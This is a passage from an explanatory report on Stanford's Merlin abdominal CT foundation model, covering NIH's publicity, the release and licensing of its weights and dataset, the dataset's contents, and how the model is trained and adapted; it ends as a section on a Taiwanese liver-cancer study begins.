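# Stanford's Merlin CT model: what was released, who uses it, and what stands between it and clinical use

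## What is Merlin, and what did NIH say it could do?

Merlin is an artificial-intelligence model for computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. Researchers at Stanford University trained it on scans, the reports radiologists had written about them, and the diagnoses in the patients' records, so that it can relate what is in an image to the words doctors use for it. Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues described the model in *Merlin* (2024), which first circulated as a preprint before *Nature* published it on 4 March 2026. They also released the model, its code and a dataset of 25,494 scans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency and a funder of the project, publicized the work on the day of the *Nature* publication in a press release, *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026). At that point Merlin was a research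 tool, and its developers hoped for regulatory approval but did not have it.

### From scan to diagnosis

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer uses them to construct images of thin cross-sections, or slices. Stacked in order, the slices form a three-dimensional image called a CT volume. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in interpreting medical images, scrolls through the stack and checks the liver, gallbladder, pancreas, kidneys, bowel, blood vessels and bones in turn. An abdominal scan can have more than 300 slices. Merlin processes the whole volume at once, whereas many earlier models worked slice by slice. Its name alludes to this, since the wizard of legend could supposedly perceive everything in the present.

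Blankemeier and colleagues say that reading such a scan "often" takes 20 minutes, and NIH's shorter item, *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (17 March 2026), gives "as long as 20 minutes". That is plausible but towards the upper end. In *Time Is Money*, a study of radiologists' reading times, 57 abdominal scans took an average of 15.8 minutes each, with a standard deviation of about five minutes. The 20-minute figure comes from *Radiologist Productivity Analytics*, in which Udare, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) examined 3,602 abdominal and pelvic reports by 33 radiologists. They found that reading times differed between radiologists in ways that specialist training did not explain. Radiologists finished faster when the patient was in hospital or in the emergency department, but using report templates made no difference.

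The radiologist then writes a report with two main parts. The findings section describes the organs, whether normal or not. It might record several gallstones, a gallbladder wall of normal thickness and an unremarkable liver. The impression section gives what matters most for the patient, which in this case might be that there are gallstones but no sign of inflammation. Of the two sections, Merlin's developers used only the findings for training, because they contain more detail.

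Hospitals also give each visit diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which they use for records and billing. The codes describe the patient's health in general, so a scan may carry a code for a disease that isn't visible in the abdomen. They are also very specific. A personal history of a blood clot in the lung and acute heart disease caused by the lungs have separate codes, though the two may look similar on a scan. Blankemeier and colleagues therefore grouped the 16,553 different codes in their data into 1,692 phenotypes, each a group of related codes that they treated as one condition.

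### How much there is to read

The case for automating some of this work rests on the number of scans. Blankemeier and colleagues cite more than 85 million CT scans a year in the United States, about a quarter of them abdominal, and some 300 million worldwide. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer, higher US count of 93 million for 2023. Just under a third of these, 30.2 million, covered the abdomen and pelvis, and about 4.5 million more were combined scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in adults.

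A shortage of radiologists to read CT scans is less certain than the Merlin paper suggests. The paper notes that US training posts in radiology grew only from 1,011 in 2006 to 1,113 in 2020, and it cites a projected shortage of more than 19,000 radiologists by 2036, against a current workforce of roughly 32,000. Later projections are milder. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the specialty's professional body, reports a federal estimate from December 2025 that supply will meet 90% of demand in 2038. The college's research arm, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, expects the workforce to grow by about 21% by 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the present rate, while demand for CT grows by up to 25%. The college says the shortage will be "not worse, but also not better". The present rate is high, though, with 2.5% of radiologists leaving the workforce in 2022, compared with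 1.1% in 2014.

Waiting times are a more direct sign of strain. Neiman Institute researchers used claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to measure the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation. The average rose from 0.091 days in 2014 to 0.193 in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase*. These averages are small because radiologists still read most studies on the day of the scan, but the share that waited a day or more grew 2.5-fold (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). An August 2026 update covering 2.9 million studies found a further 27% rise from 2023 to 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2026). For CT alone, the wait had grown by 381% since 2014, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*.

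The Harvard economist David Cutler, however, argued in April 2026 that Americans' use of imaging had fallen and that this had "helped to minimize a potential shortage of radiologists" (Radiology Business, *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*). *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) sets out the Neiman Institute's objection that Cutler relied on a study whose data end in 2016, and that use of CT and MRI has risen substantially since. The institute speaks for the profession whose numbers are in dispute, which is a reason for some caution, but it seems to be right on this point, because a slowdown before 2016 is weak evidence about queues that lengthened after 2021.

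### The terms needed to follow the research

Most imaging software does one job. To build a tool that detects kidney stones, a developer collects scans, pays specialists to label them and trains a model, then starts again for the next condition. A **foundation model** is meant to avoid this repetition. Its developers train it once on broad data, then use or adapt it for many tasks. Merlin, for instance, can spot gallstones and estimate someone's risk of diabetes. It is also a **vision-language model**, meaning it learned from images and text together. It can, for example, rank 64 reports by how well they fit a given scan.

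Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called its **weights**, which are needed to run it. A hospital that downloads Merlin's weights can try the model on its own scans without training it again.

Merlin turns each scan into an **embedding**, a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same with text, and it is trained to give matching scans and texts similar embeddings, so the embedding of a scan showing ascites (fluid in the abdomen) should be close to that of a sentence describing it. This makes **zero-shot** use possible, meaning use on a task for which the model has had no training examples. To look for ascites, a user supplies phrases such as "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites", and the software checks which kind of phrase is closer to the scan.

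Researchers can use labelled examples to build on the model in two common ways. In a **linear probe**, they leave the model unchanged and train a simple classifier on its embeddings. A hospital with chest scans labelled for emphysema could build an emphysema detector this way. In **fine-tuning**, they change the model's weights. Merlin's developers fine-tuned it on data from patients whose later diagnoses they knew, so that it could estimate who was likely to develop diseases such as osteoporosis within five years.

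Two scores come up throughout the research. The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Merlin averaged 0.81 across 692 phenotypes, which means it ranked such pairs correctly about 81 times in 100. NIH explained the result this way on 4 March.

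In its 17 March item, NIH wrote more loosely that Merlin "predicted the correct diagnosis with more than 81% accuracy", which is a different and much stronger claim. Suppose 20 in 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model with an AUROC of about 0.8 catches 14 of them but wrongly flags a quarter of the healthy patients. That makes 245 false alarms, so only about one in 19 flagged patients is ill. If the disease were rarer, the AUROC would stay the same, but an even smaller share of flagged patients would be ill.

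The **F1 score** does take false alarms into account. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 20 of 100 scans show gallstones and a model flags 25 scans, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67. Flagging all 100 scans would raise its recall to 1 but lower its precision to 0.20 and its F1 score to 0.33.

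### Stanford's part and NIH's part

Stanford developed Merlin in a project led by Akshay Chaudhari, a professor of radiology and biomedical data science. Louis Blankemeier and Ashwin Kumar, the joint first authors, did the work as graduate students there. Their co-authors include researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, UC Berkeley, University Hospital Zurich, Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in Brazil and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. Collaborators at Wisconsin tested the model on one outside collection of scans, and collaborators at Berkeley and Chang Gung tested it on another.

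NIH paid for a large part of the work on Merlin and publicised it in a press release. The money came through its institutes for biomedical imaging, for heart, lung and blood diseases, and for arthritis and musculoskeletal and skin diseases. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, another federal funder, also contributed, as did the Promedica Foundation. According to Blankemeier and colleagues, no funder took part in designing the study, analysing the results or writing the paper. Merlin is therefore not an NIH product, and the press release is not an official judgement that the model is fit for patients. The only NIH official quoted in the release, Bruce Tromberg, director of the imaging institute, mainly praised the training data.

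The two NIH texts are summaries, and the paper is a better source for details. For example, NIH says Merlin was trained on "nearly one million" diagnosis codes, but the paper's figure is 1.8 million. The smaller number may come from the older of the two ICD versions in the data, which accounts for 954,013 codes in the full collection.

### What NIH said about the future

In the release, Blankemeier said Merlin might take its users past traditional radiology, so that they could "jump straight from imaging to a possible diagnosis". That would skip the current process, in which a radiologist interprets the scan and the patient often needs further tests and examinations before getting a diagnosis. NIH called that process lengthy and likely to become more cumbersome as the shortage of physicians grows. The 17 March item adds that Merlin might shorten the reading of scans.

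Neither text reports an experiment in which radiologists worked faster with Merlin. Curtis Langlotz, a Merlin co-author who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that "in some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", because radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real. He was speaking of such algorithms in general, but radiologists would need to check a list of possible findings from Merlin in the same way.

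NIH reported the researchers' "high hopes" that they could soon "leverage prior precedent to obtain regulatory approval for simpler tasks". Precedent here presumably means similar software that regulators have already allowed onto the market. More complicated work, such as writing radiology reports, would come after further refinement. The 17 March item repeats this plan and explains that report writing would come later because Merlin tended to leave findings out of the reports it drafted.

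The release does not make clear which tasks count as simple. It first gives identifying anatomical features as an example of a simple task, but further down Kumar lists identifying and outlining organs among the "more complicated" tasks that required additional training, and the later item says Merlin struggled with them. Kumar's example of something the model could do "head-on" was predicting diagnosis codes. Software that suggests billing codes could be nearly the same as software that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, but the two uses would pose very different risks to a patient. NIH did not say which use the researchers had in mind.

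Neither text gives a date more specific than "soon", and NIH named no product, no application to a regulator and no programme of its own for bringing Merlin into clinics. It was passing on a research team's hope. The accompanying practical advice was that people who wanted to work with the model straight away should fine-tune it on their own data to suit their needs.

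## What exactly was released, when, and on what terms?

A hospital or laboratory can download most of what it needs to follow that advice. Merlin's developers have released the model's weights, the code for running it, and the Stanford scans and reports used to develop it. Most of this was available before *Nature* published the paper in March 2026. The weights are free for almost any use, but the scans are free only for non-commercial research.

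The weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the code is on GitHub, a site for sharing software. PyPI, the main index of Python software, has a packaged version called merlin-vlm that installs with one command. Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) distributes the Merlin dataset, and its general terms are in *AIMI Shared Datasets*.

| Item | Where it is | Licence or terms | Date |
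|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights (1.08 GB) | Hugging Face | MIT licence | About the second half of 2024 |
| Report-writing weights | Hugging Face | MIT licence | Between September and December 2025 |
| Weights for five-year disease prediction, and a file for outlining organs | Hugging Face | MIT licence | Between September 2025 and June 2026 |
| Code for running Merlin | GitHub | Licence file in the repository | By February 2025 |
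| merlin-vlm package | PyPI | Same code as on GitHub | By February 2025 |
| Code for outlining organs (segmentation) | Separate repository, linked from the main one | Set by that repository | By June 2026 |
| Merlin dataset | AIMI, through the data-sharing platform Redivis | Free for non-commercial research under a data use agreement; commercial licence otherwise | By 2025 |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, share or sell the material, provided they keep the copyright notice. The material comes with no warranty.

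### A release in stages

In their June 2024 preprint, Blankemeier and colleagues planned to release the models, code and dataset after manually removing all protected health information. They released the weights first, and by September 2025 the main file had been on Hugging Face for about a year under the MIT licence. Its name includes what looks like a date, 2 April 2024, and the file available in June 2026 still had the same name. So anyone who downloaded Merlin after NIH's announcement got a model that the team had apparently finished training two months before the preprint.

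Blankemeier and colleagues had the code and the Python package online by February 2025. The dataset's exact release date is less clear, but it also came before the *Nature* paper. Blankemeier and colleagues announced the dataset in version 0.0.6 of the package, where they still asked users to cite the 2024 preprint. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University were working with the scans by 2025, when they presented a related paper at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. They produced *Merlin Plus*, a set of organ outlines for the scans. As collaborators of the Stanford team, they might have had early access, but they also directed other people to an AIMI download page. *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification*, from January 2026, used the released labels and the released split into training and test scans.

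The report-writing weights became available in late 2025. They were not among the model's files on Hugging Face in September, but Stanford MIMI, the research group which hosts the model there, listed them in December.

The main addition in March 2026 was a peer-reviewed paper with far more outside testing. It used 44,098 scans from three outside sites, compared with 7,000 from one outside medical centre in the preprint. The title also changed from a "foundation model" to a "foundation model and dataset". The next version of the package, 0.0.7, cites the *Nature* paper, and in it Blankemeier and colleagues link to the separate code for outlining organs.

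The publicity may have helped bring in users. In June 2026, when Blankemeier and colleagues had the full set of weights online, the model's Hugging Face page showed 11,324 downloads for the preceding month. One laboratory can account for many downloads, so the figure is not a count of users.

### What the dataset contains

The Merlin dataset has 25,494 scans from 18,317 patients, and each scan is paired with its radiology report. Stanford performed the scans between December 2012 and October 2018. The team found them by searching the hospital's research database for nine billing codes, which cover CT of the abdomen, the pelvis, or both.

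NIH repeated the researchers' description of the Merlin dataset as the largest collection of abdominal CT data to date. That claim needs qualifying because another collection, MedVL-CT69K, has 272,124 scans from 69,086 patients. *Super-Generalist* (2026), a study of medical image models, draws on both. The comparison isn't exact, since MedVL-CT69K also covers the chest and other parts of the body, as Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NV-Reason-CT*. Merlin's may still be the largest abdominal collection with reports that outside researchers can download.

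The dataset contains one CT volume for each examination. An examination often produces several series of images, such as one before an injection of contrast dye and others at intervals after it. Blankemeier and colleagues kept the series with the most slices, and the average scan in their collection has about 416. This rule might have favoured series without dye, in which many of the abnormalities described in the report would be hard to see. The labels stored with the images were often missing or wrong, so the team checked the timing of the dye with a program that recognises it. The program classed 0.26% of the chosen series as having no dye and 97% as portal venous, the phase about a minute after injection when the dye has reached the veins of the liver.

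That makes the dataset fairly uniform, which helps with training. But it also prevents users from comparing different phases of the same examination, which radiologists do when they assess some liver and kidney tumours.

**De-identification.** Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which keeps details about the patient alongside the image. The team converted the scans to NIfTI, a simpler research format, and removed the identifying details. In the preprint, the team also planned a manual review for personal health information before release. An ethics board had approved the study and waived patient consent because the team used existing records.

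The original collection was slightly larger, at 25,528 scans from 18,321 patients. The missing 34 scans and four patients may have dropped out during that review. The loss is spread over all three parts of the dataset, as the counts in the paper and those that Myronenko and colleagues give for the released files show:

| Part | Scans in the paper | Scans released | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,331 | 15,314 | 17 |
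| Validation (for tuning a model during development) | 5,060 | 5,055 | 5 |
| Test | 5,137 | 5,125 | 12 |
| Total | 25,528 | 25,494 | 34 |

A difference of 12 test scans will hardly change an average score, though it could slightly affect the score for a rare finding. Of the released test scans, 43 have reports but no labels for findings, so researchers can use the remaining 5,082 to score a classifier.

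Keeping each patient in only one part is more important, because a model could otherwise do well on the test by recognising people from its training data. Blankemeier and colleagues describe this safeguard in a garbled sentence, which taken literally would rule out several scans of one patient within the same part. But the three parts have 11,010, 3,644 and 3,667 patients, which add up to the 18,321 patients in the whole collection, so no patient is in more than one part.

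**Labels and metadata.** PYCAD, a medical-imaging software vendor, gives the fullest list of the accompanying files. It includes the data's division into three parts, the findings from the reports, labels for diseases visible on the scan, labels for five-year disease prediction, and information about the patients and how the scans were made.

The labels for visible disease cover 30 findings, each labeled positive, negative or missing (not mentioned in the report). The developers extracted the labels from the reports with a program, so the labels reflect what a radiologist wrote during routine work. If the radiologist overlooked a small kidney stone, the label will be wrong or missing, and a model that correctly detects the stone could be scored as wrong.

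The five-year labels come from later diagnosis codes. They show whether a patient developed a disease within five years of the scan, and exclude patients who already had the disease or whose records ended too soon.

### Did all the patients come through the emergency department?

Sources differ on where the patients came from. Johns Hopkins University and *Super-Generalist* both give the source as the Stanford Hospital Emergency Department, but Blankemeier and colleagues report that 37% of the patients were inpatients, 35% came from emergency services, 16% were outpatients and 8% were in hospital for observation. *Merlin Plus* (2026), a newer paper on an expanded version of the data, refers only to the Stanford hospital image archive.

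The original paper's breakdown is the best evidence, because the team that compiled it had the records. Some inpatients presumably came in through the emergency department, which might explain part of the confusion, but it is hard to explain the outpatients this way.

Where the scans came from affects how far results carry over to other settings. People scanned in an emergency are more likely to have appendicitis or a blocked bowel than people scanned at a planned follow-up. Even with the mixed origins the paper describes, this is a group of sick patients, and 68% of the test set had codes in the abdominal pain group. A clinic that mostly scans outpatients should expect a different mix of diseases.

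The patients' average age was 53.8, and 56% were women. By their own description, 47% were non-Hispanic white, 15% Asian and 5% Black, but race or ethnicity was unknown for 28%. So many unknowns would make it difficult to measure how well a model works for smaller racial and ethnic groups.

### What is missing

The raw diagnosis codes appear to be absent, since PYCAD's list of files does not include them. Without them, other researchers cannot repeat the original training exactly, though this may not matter much for detecting findings. A version of Merlin trained on reports alone reached an average F1 score of 0.730 on the 30 findings, compared with 0.741 for the full model, and Blankemeier and colleagues doubt that the codes are worth the effort where they are hard to get. The missing codes matter more for the phenotype results, because a user can run Merlin's phenotype classifier on the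 released scans but has no codes to check its predictions against.

The dataset also leaves out the 44,098 scans from other sites. All the released scans are from Stanford, so an outside group can repeat the developers' internal tests but not most of their external validation. It can repeat only the external tests that used VerSe and TotalSegmentator, two collections that were already public.

Blankemeier and colleagues' instructions on GitHub cover loading Merlin, producing embeddings, classifying phenotypes, predicting disease and drafting reports, but they do not include a script for training the model from scratch. The paper gives the main training settings, such as the learning rate and a batch size of 18 scans on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. A capable team could write its own training code from these, though small differences in the code can change the results.

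The original release had no patient identifiers or scan dates either, and the 2026 *Merlin Plus* paper adds them. *Merlin Plus* reports that 3,830 of the patients had two or more scans, so about 11,000 of the 25,494 scans (43%) belong to someone who appears more than once. The official split kept each patient's scans together, but anyone who reshuffled them would probably have put the same patient into both training and test data, with no way of noticing. Researchers also could not follow a tumour from one scan to the next.

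The released report-writing model does not seem to be the one in the paper. Blankemeier and colleagues connected Merlin to RadLlama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters (weights), in their experiments. The file on Hugging Face has "gpt2" in its name, and GPT-2 is an older OpenAI language model whose largest version has only about 1.5 billion parameters. The file name is not proof, but it is a good reason to treat the paper's report-writing scores as results for a different model until someone has tested the released one.

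Licensing may explain the substitution. RadLlama-7B is based on Meta's Llama 2 and was further trained on records from MIMIC, a hospital database with controlled access. Both have their own conditions, so including the model in a collection of files under the MIT licence would be awkward.

### What the terms allow

A hospital that wants to try Merlin on its own patients' scans can download the weights under the MIT licence and fine-tune them on its own data, as NIH suggested, without using the Merlin dataset. It must still follow the privacy rules for its own records. The licence covers only permission to use the files, so a company that wants to sell a medical product must separately satisfy regulators.

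The dataset has stricter conditions. Users must accept a data use agreement to access it. Stanford AIMI offers its collections "at no charge for non-commercial research use" and expects users to credit AIMI in publications. Commercial use requires a commercial licence. Because this requirement depends on how the data is used, a university laboratory that trains a model for a start-up would seem to need a licence too.

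The same condition can apply to a company that has no plans to train on the Stanford scans. Suppose a company fine-tunes the free weights on scans from a partner hospital, then wants to measure the product's performance on the 5,125 Stanford test scans. Even that testing would be a commercial purpose on any ordinary reading.

The terms are least clear for models trained on the dataset. AIMI's general terms concern the use of data and do not mention weights, so it is unclear whether a model that an academic group trained under the free research terms can later go into a commercial product. Merlin's own weights are more clearly licensed than most, since a Stanford group trained them on Stanford data and chose the MIT licence itself. A company that downloads only those weights has not had to accept the data use agreement. However, the MIT licence was written for software and does not address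 rights in the patient data used to train a model.

The *ACT volume-report model (clip_3d_ctrate_merlin_v1)*, from another group, is available for academic research only. This is stricter than Merlin's licence, although both models were apparently trained on the same Stanford scans. Judging by its name, the ACT model was trained on the Merlin dataset and CT-RATE, a collection of chest scans. Its developers also remind users that the source datasets' terms apply to any data they use with the model.

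A company that plans to sell something built on Merlin would be wise to ask Stanford to say in writing whether the MIT licence covers commercial products based on the released weights, with no further claim arising from the training data. It would also be wise to get a written answer on whether further training on the Merlin dataset would bring the whole resulting model under the commercial licence.

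## How does Merlin work, and how can a hospital adapt it to its own scans?

Merlin consists of two neural networks, one for scans and one for text. Blankemeier and colleagues trained them together to match scans with their reports, and also trained the scan network to predict diagnosis codes. A hospital can use Merlin as it is, add a small classifier to it, or retrain some or all of it.

### The two encoders

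The image encoder, which turns a scan into an embedding, is a ResNet-152, a 152-layer network designed for flat images. It slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image to detect local patterns such as edges, and its deeper layers combine these into larger shapes. Blankemeier and colleagues started with a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "inflated" it to three dimensions by copying each kernel along the third axis, so that a 3 by 3 grid became a 3 by 3 by 3 block. This gave the network some ability to detect edges and textures before it had processed any CT scans.

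The network gradually shrinks a scan to a grid of 7 by 7 by 10 cells, with 2,048 numbers in each. Given the scan dimensions described below, each cell corresponds to a cube of the body 48 mm on a side, although its numbers also depend on the surrounding tissue. The network then condenses the grid into a single list of 2,048 numbers, which researchers use for linear probes. It also produces a shorter list of 512 numbers for comparison with text.

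The text encoder is Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical documents. It accepts up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the older image-and-text models OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP accept 77 and 256. The findings sections in the Stanford data average about 394 tokens, and 21% have more than 512, so either of those models would have cut off much of the text. The *ACT volume-report model (clip_3d_ctrate_merlin_v1)* still has a limit of 77 tokens.

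### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Merlin has one loss for reports and another for diagnosis codes.

The report loss, InfoNCE, is contrastive, which means that it compares the right report for a scan with wrong ones. Kartika, Ma and colleagues (2026) write it out in *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model*, a study that adapted Merlin to liver cancer:

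L(report) = −(1/2N) Σᵢ { log [ exp(s(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ] + log [ exp(s(tᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(tᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ] }

- N is the number of scan–report pairs in a batch, the group that the model processes together. For Merlin it is 18.
- vᵢ is the embedding of scan i, and tᵢ is the embedding of its own report.
- tⱼ and vⱼ run over all the reports and scans in the batch, including the right one.
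- s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.
- τ, the temperature, controls how much a difference in similarity counts.

The first fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right report when the model compares one scan with all 18 reports. The second is the share that goes to the right scan when the model compares one report with all 18 scans. A model that guessed would give the right answer 1/18 of the total, for a loss of 2.89. If it gave the right answer half the total, the loss would be 0.69.

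Suppose the right report's similarity score is 0.1 higher than a wrong one's. At a temperature of 0.07, the right report gets 4.2 times the wrong one's share, compared with 1.1 times at a temperature of 1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the wrong reports whose scores are closest to the right one's.

The second loss, binary cross-entropy, treats each of the 1,692 phenotypes as a separate yes-or-no question. Its standard form is:

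L(phenotype) = −(1/K) Σₖ [ yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ]

K is the number of phenotypes. yₖ is 1 if the patient's visit had a code for phenotype k and 0 if not, and pₖ is the model's predicted probability of that phenotype. For a patient who has the condition, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. Phenotypes form a hierarchy, and Blankemeier and colleagues marked patients with a specific phenotype as positive for the broader phenotypes above it. They trained the released model on both losses at the same time.

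### Splitting the reports

Training on full reports prepares the model poorly for zero-shot use, where the text is a short phrase such as "no ascites". Blankemeier and colleagues also suspected that the model might learn to match scans to reports from a few conspicuous phrases and ignore the rest. So they used simple text-matching rules to split each findings section into 12 parts, such as the liver and bile ducts, the pancreas, and the bones and muscles. They alternated between training on a batch of full reports and a batch with only one part of each report, such as the text on the spleen for all 18 patients. When the rules didn't find that part, the researchers used the full report instead.

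With this splitting, many patients in a batch can have exactly the same words about the spleen, because Stanford radiologists use a standard template for normal organs. The loss still counts the other patients' identical words as wrong answers. If nine of the 18 texts are identical, the right one can't get more than a ninth of the total, however good the model is. Even so, the splitting improved zero-shot detection more than any other choice the developers tested.

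### What the training cost

Training took about 160 hours, nearly a week, on one Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics card. The card's memory limited each batch to 18 scans, even with half-precision numbers and with intermediate results recalculated instead of stored. Blankemeier and colleagues' weights file has "epoch_99" in its name, which suggests 100 passes through the 15,331 training scans. That would mean about 85,000 weight updates and 1.6 hours per pass.

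*Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes how other researchers retrained the Merlin architecture with much the same recipe, using A6000 cards and again 18 scans per card and 100 passes. A hospital could therefore afford the computing for its own model, but collecting and cleaning thousands of scans with reports would probably be harder. One drawback of the small batch is that the model compares each scan with only 17 wrong reports at a time. Blankemeier and colleagues list larger batches among the likely improvements.

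### One scan, from file to embedding

A hospital that installs the released package has to present its scans in the form that Merlin was trained on. The preparation has four steps:

1. Reorient the volume so that its axes run from left to right, back to front and bottom to top.
2. Resample it so that each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, measures 1.5 by 1.5 mm within the slice and 3 mm along the body.
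3. Clip the densities to between −1000 and 1000 Hounsfield units, the CT scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.
4. Crop the volume around its centre, or pad it with empty space, to get 224 by 224 by 160 voxels.

The clipping removes little besides the exact density of metal and very dense bone. But the wide range compresses the differences between soft tissues, so two tissues that differ by 20 units end up only 0.01 apart.

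The resulting box measures 336 by 336 by 480 mm (224 × 1.5 mm and 160 × 3 mm) and has about 8 million voxels. An average Stanford scan has 416 slices, or 109 million voxels at the usual 512 by 512 pixels per slice, so the model works from about 7% as many voxels as the average scan contains.

Some of that reduction comes from cropping. For a patient 400 mm wide, the crop removes 32 mm from each side. Most of this may be skin and fat, but it could include a hernia or a mass in the flank. If the patient lies off-centre, the crop removes more from one side. Length is less of a problem for a scan of the abdomen and pelvis alone. But a combined scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis might be 650 mm long and would lose 85 mm at each end, including part of the lower pelvis. A hospital should cut such a scan down to the abdomen first.

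Resampling affects small lesions more. Each voxel is 6.75 mm³, so a round kidney stone 3 mm across fills about two voxels, and a 10 mm liver lesion about 78. A stone that was sharp on the original 1 mm slices may fade into the surrounding tissue or fall between two of the new slices. Dividing thick slices into thinner ones adds voxels but doesn't restore detail. At one of the developers' outside test sites, 98% of the scans had slices thicker than 3 mm.

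According to *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a set of questions about tumours on CT, the models RadFM and M3D instead resize the entire scan to 64 and 32 slices respectively. This avoids cropping, but with 32 slices, a 480 mm scan has only one slice every 15 mm. Resizing also makes an organ's apparent size depend on how much of the body the scan covered.

### A zero-shot check for ascites

With the scan prepared, the image encoder produces its embedding and the text encoder does the same for two sets of phrases, one for the presence of a finding and one for its absence. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the scan and each phrase, averages each set, and chooses the set with the higher average. In this example for ascites, the first and fourth phrases are the developers' own, and the others and all the scores are invented:

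| Phrase | Set | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "large volume ascites present" | Present | 0.30 |
| "small volume ascites" | Present | 0.26 |
| "ascites around the liver" | Present | 0.25 |
| "no ascites" | Absent | 0.26 |
| "no free fluid in the abdomen" | Absent | 0.24 |

The "present" phrases average 0.27 and the "absent" phrases 0.25, so Merlin classifies the scan as showing ascites. The difference of 0.02 is not a probability, and a difference of 0.2 would give the same answer.

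The answer also depends on the choice of phrases. Suppose someone adds "ascites with cancer of the abdominal lining" to the first set. This patient has no such cancer, so the phrase scores only 0.15, which lowers the average to 0.24 and changes the answer to no ascites. A hospital should therefore test its phrases on scans with known answers and then keep them fixed. It could also use those scans to choose a minimum difference between the averages, if false alarms and missed cases don't matter equally to it.

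### Ways to adapt the model

In zero-shot use, Merlin learns nothing from the hospital's own patients. There are four main ways to change that:

| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nothing in Merlin; the hospital trains a separate classifier | Labelled scans and little computing |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights of the encoder or encoders in use | Labels or reports, and up to 48 GB of graphics memory |
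| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Small added matrices, about 1% of the total | Labels or reports, and about 28 GB |
| Added decoder | A new network that draws outlines, usually along with the encoder | Scans with organs or lesions already outlined |

**A linear probe** takes the least computation. Merlin processes each scan once, and the classifier then needs only 2,048 weights and a constant for each condition, which an ordinary computer can fit. Blankemeier and colleagues used this method to extend Merlin to the chest. They trained probes for 24 conditions on 57,468 chest scans from one outside site, with labels that a language model extracted from the reports. A probe can use only what is already in the embedding, so it can't detect a small stone if the encoder has discarded the information about it.

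**Full fine-tuning** can change which features the encoder detects, but a model with so many adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset. To predict whether patients would develop each of six diseases within five years, the developers gave the encoder a separate output for each disease and trained it with only 69 to 136 positive cases per disease.

**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common version, the new weights are:

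W′ = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the original matrix, A and B are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α scales the correction. A 768 by 768 matrix in Merlin's text encoder has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 24,576 weights, about 4% as many.

Report writing uses the same method. Blankemeier and colleagues passed the image encoder's 490 grid cells through a single new layer to a language model, then used LoRA to train about 5% of the language model's weights. The combined model drafts a report one organ system at a time. *DeepTumorVQA* adapted Merlin and a language model in this way to answer questions about tumours, which took about 48 hours of training. *nnFoundation* (2026), a study of foundation models for radiology, keeps the image encoder frozen and trains the connecting layer first, then the language model. It also tunes the field of view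 separately for each encoder, a sensible precaution for a hospital whose scans do not fit Merlin's input volume.

**A decoder** is needed to outline organs or tumours, because an embedding contains no outlines. Blankemeier and colleagues added a U-Net decoder, which enlarges the encoder's coarse grid step by step and takes finer detail from the encoder's earlier layers. They trained it with 293 outlined scans and used 74 more to tune it. Such a model can run quickly. *Multimodal Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts for 3D Medical Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) lists a fine-tuned Merlin at 3 GB of graphics memory and 96 million voxels per second, which is less than a tenth of a second for one prepared scan.

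### A liver-cancer test in Taiwan

The fullest account of a hospital adapting Merlin comes from Kartika and colleagues at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital and Chang Gung University in Taiwan. They wanted to detect hepatocellular carcinoma, which accounts for about 80% of cancers that begin in the liver. In November 2026 they corrected the results they had published in July, and the corrected figures are much lower.

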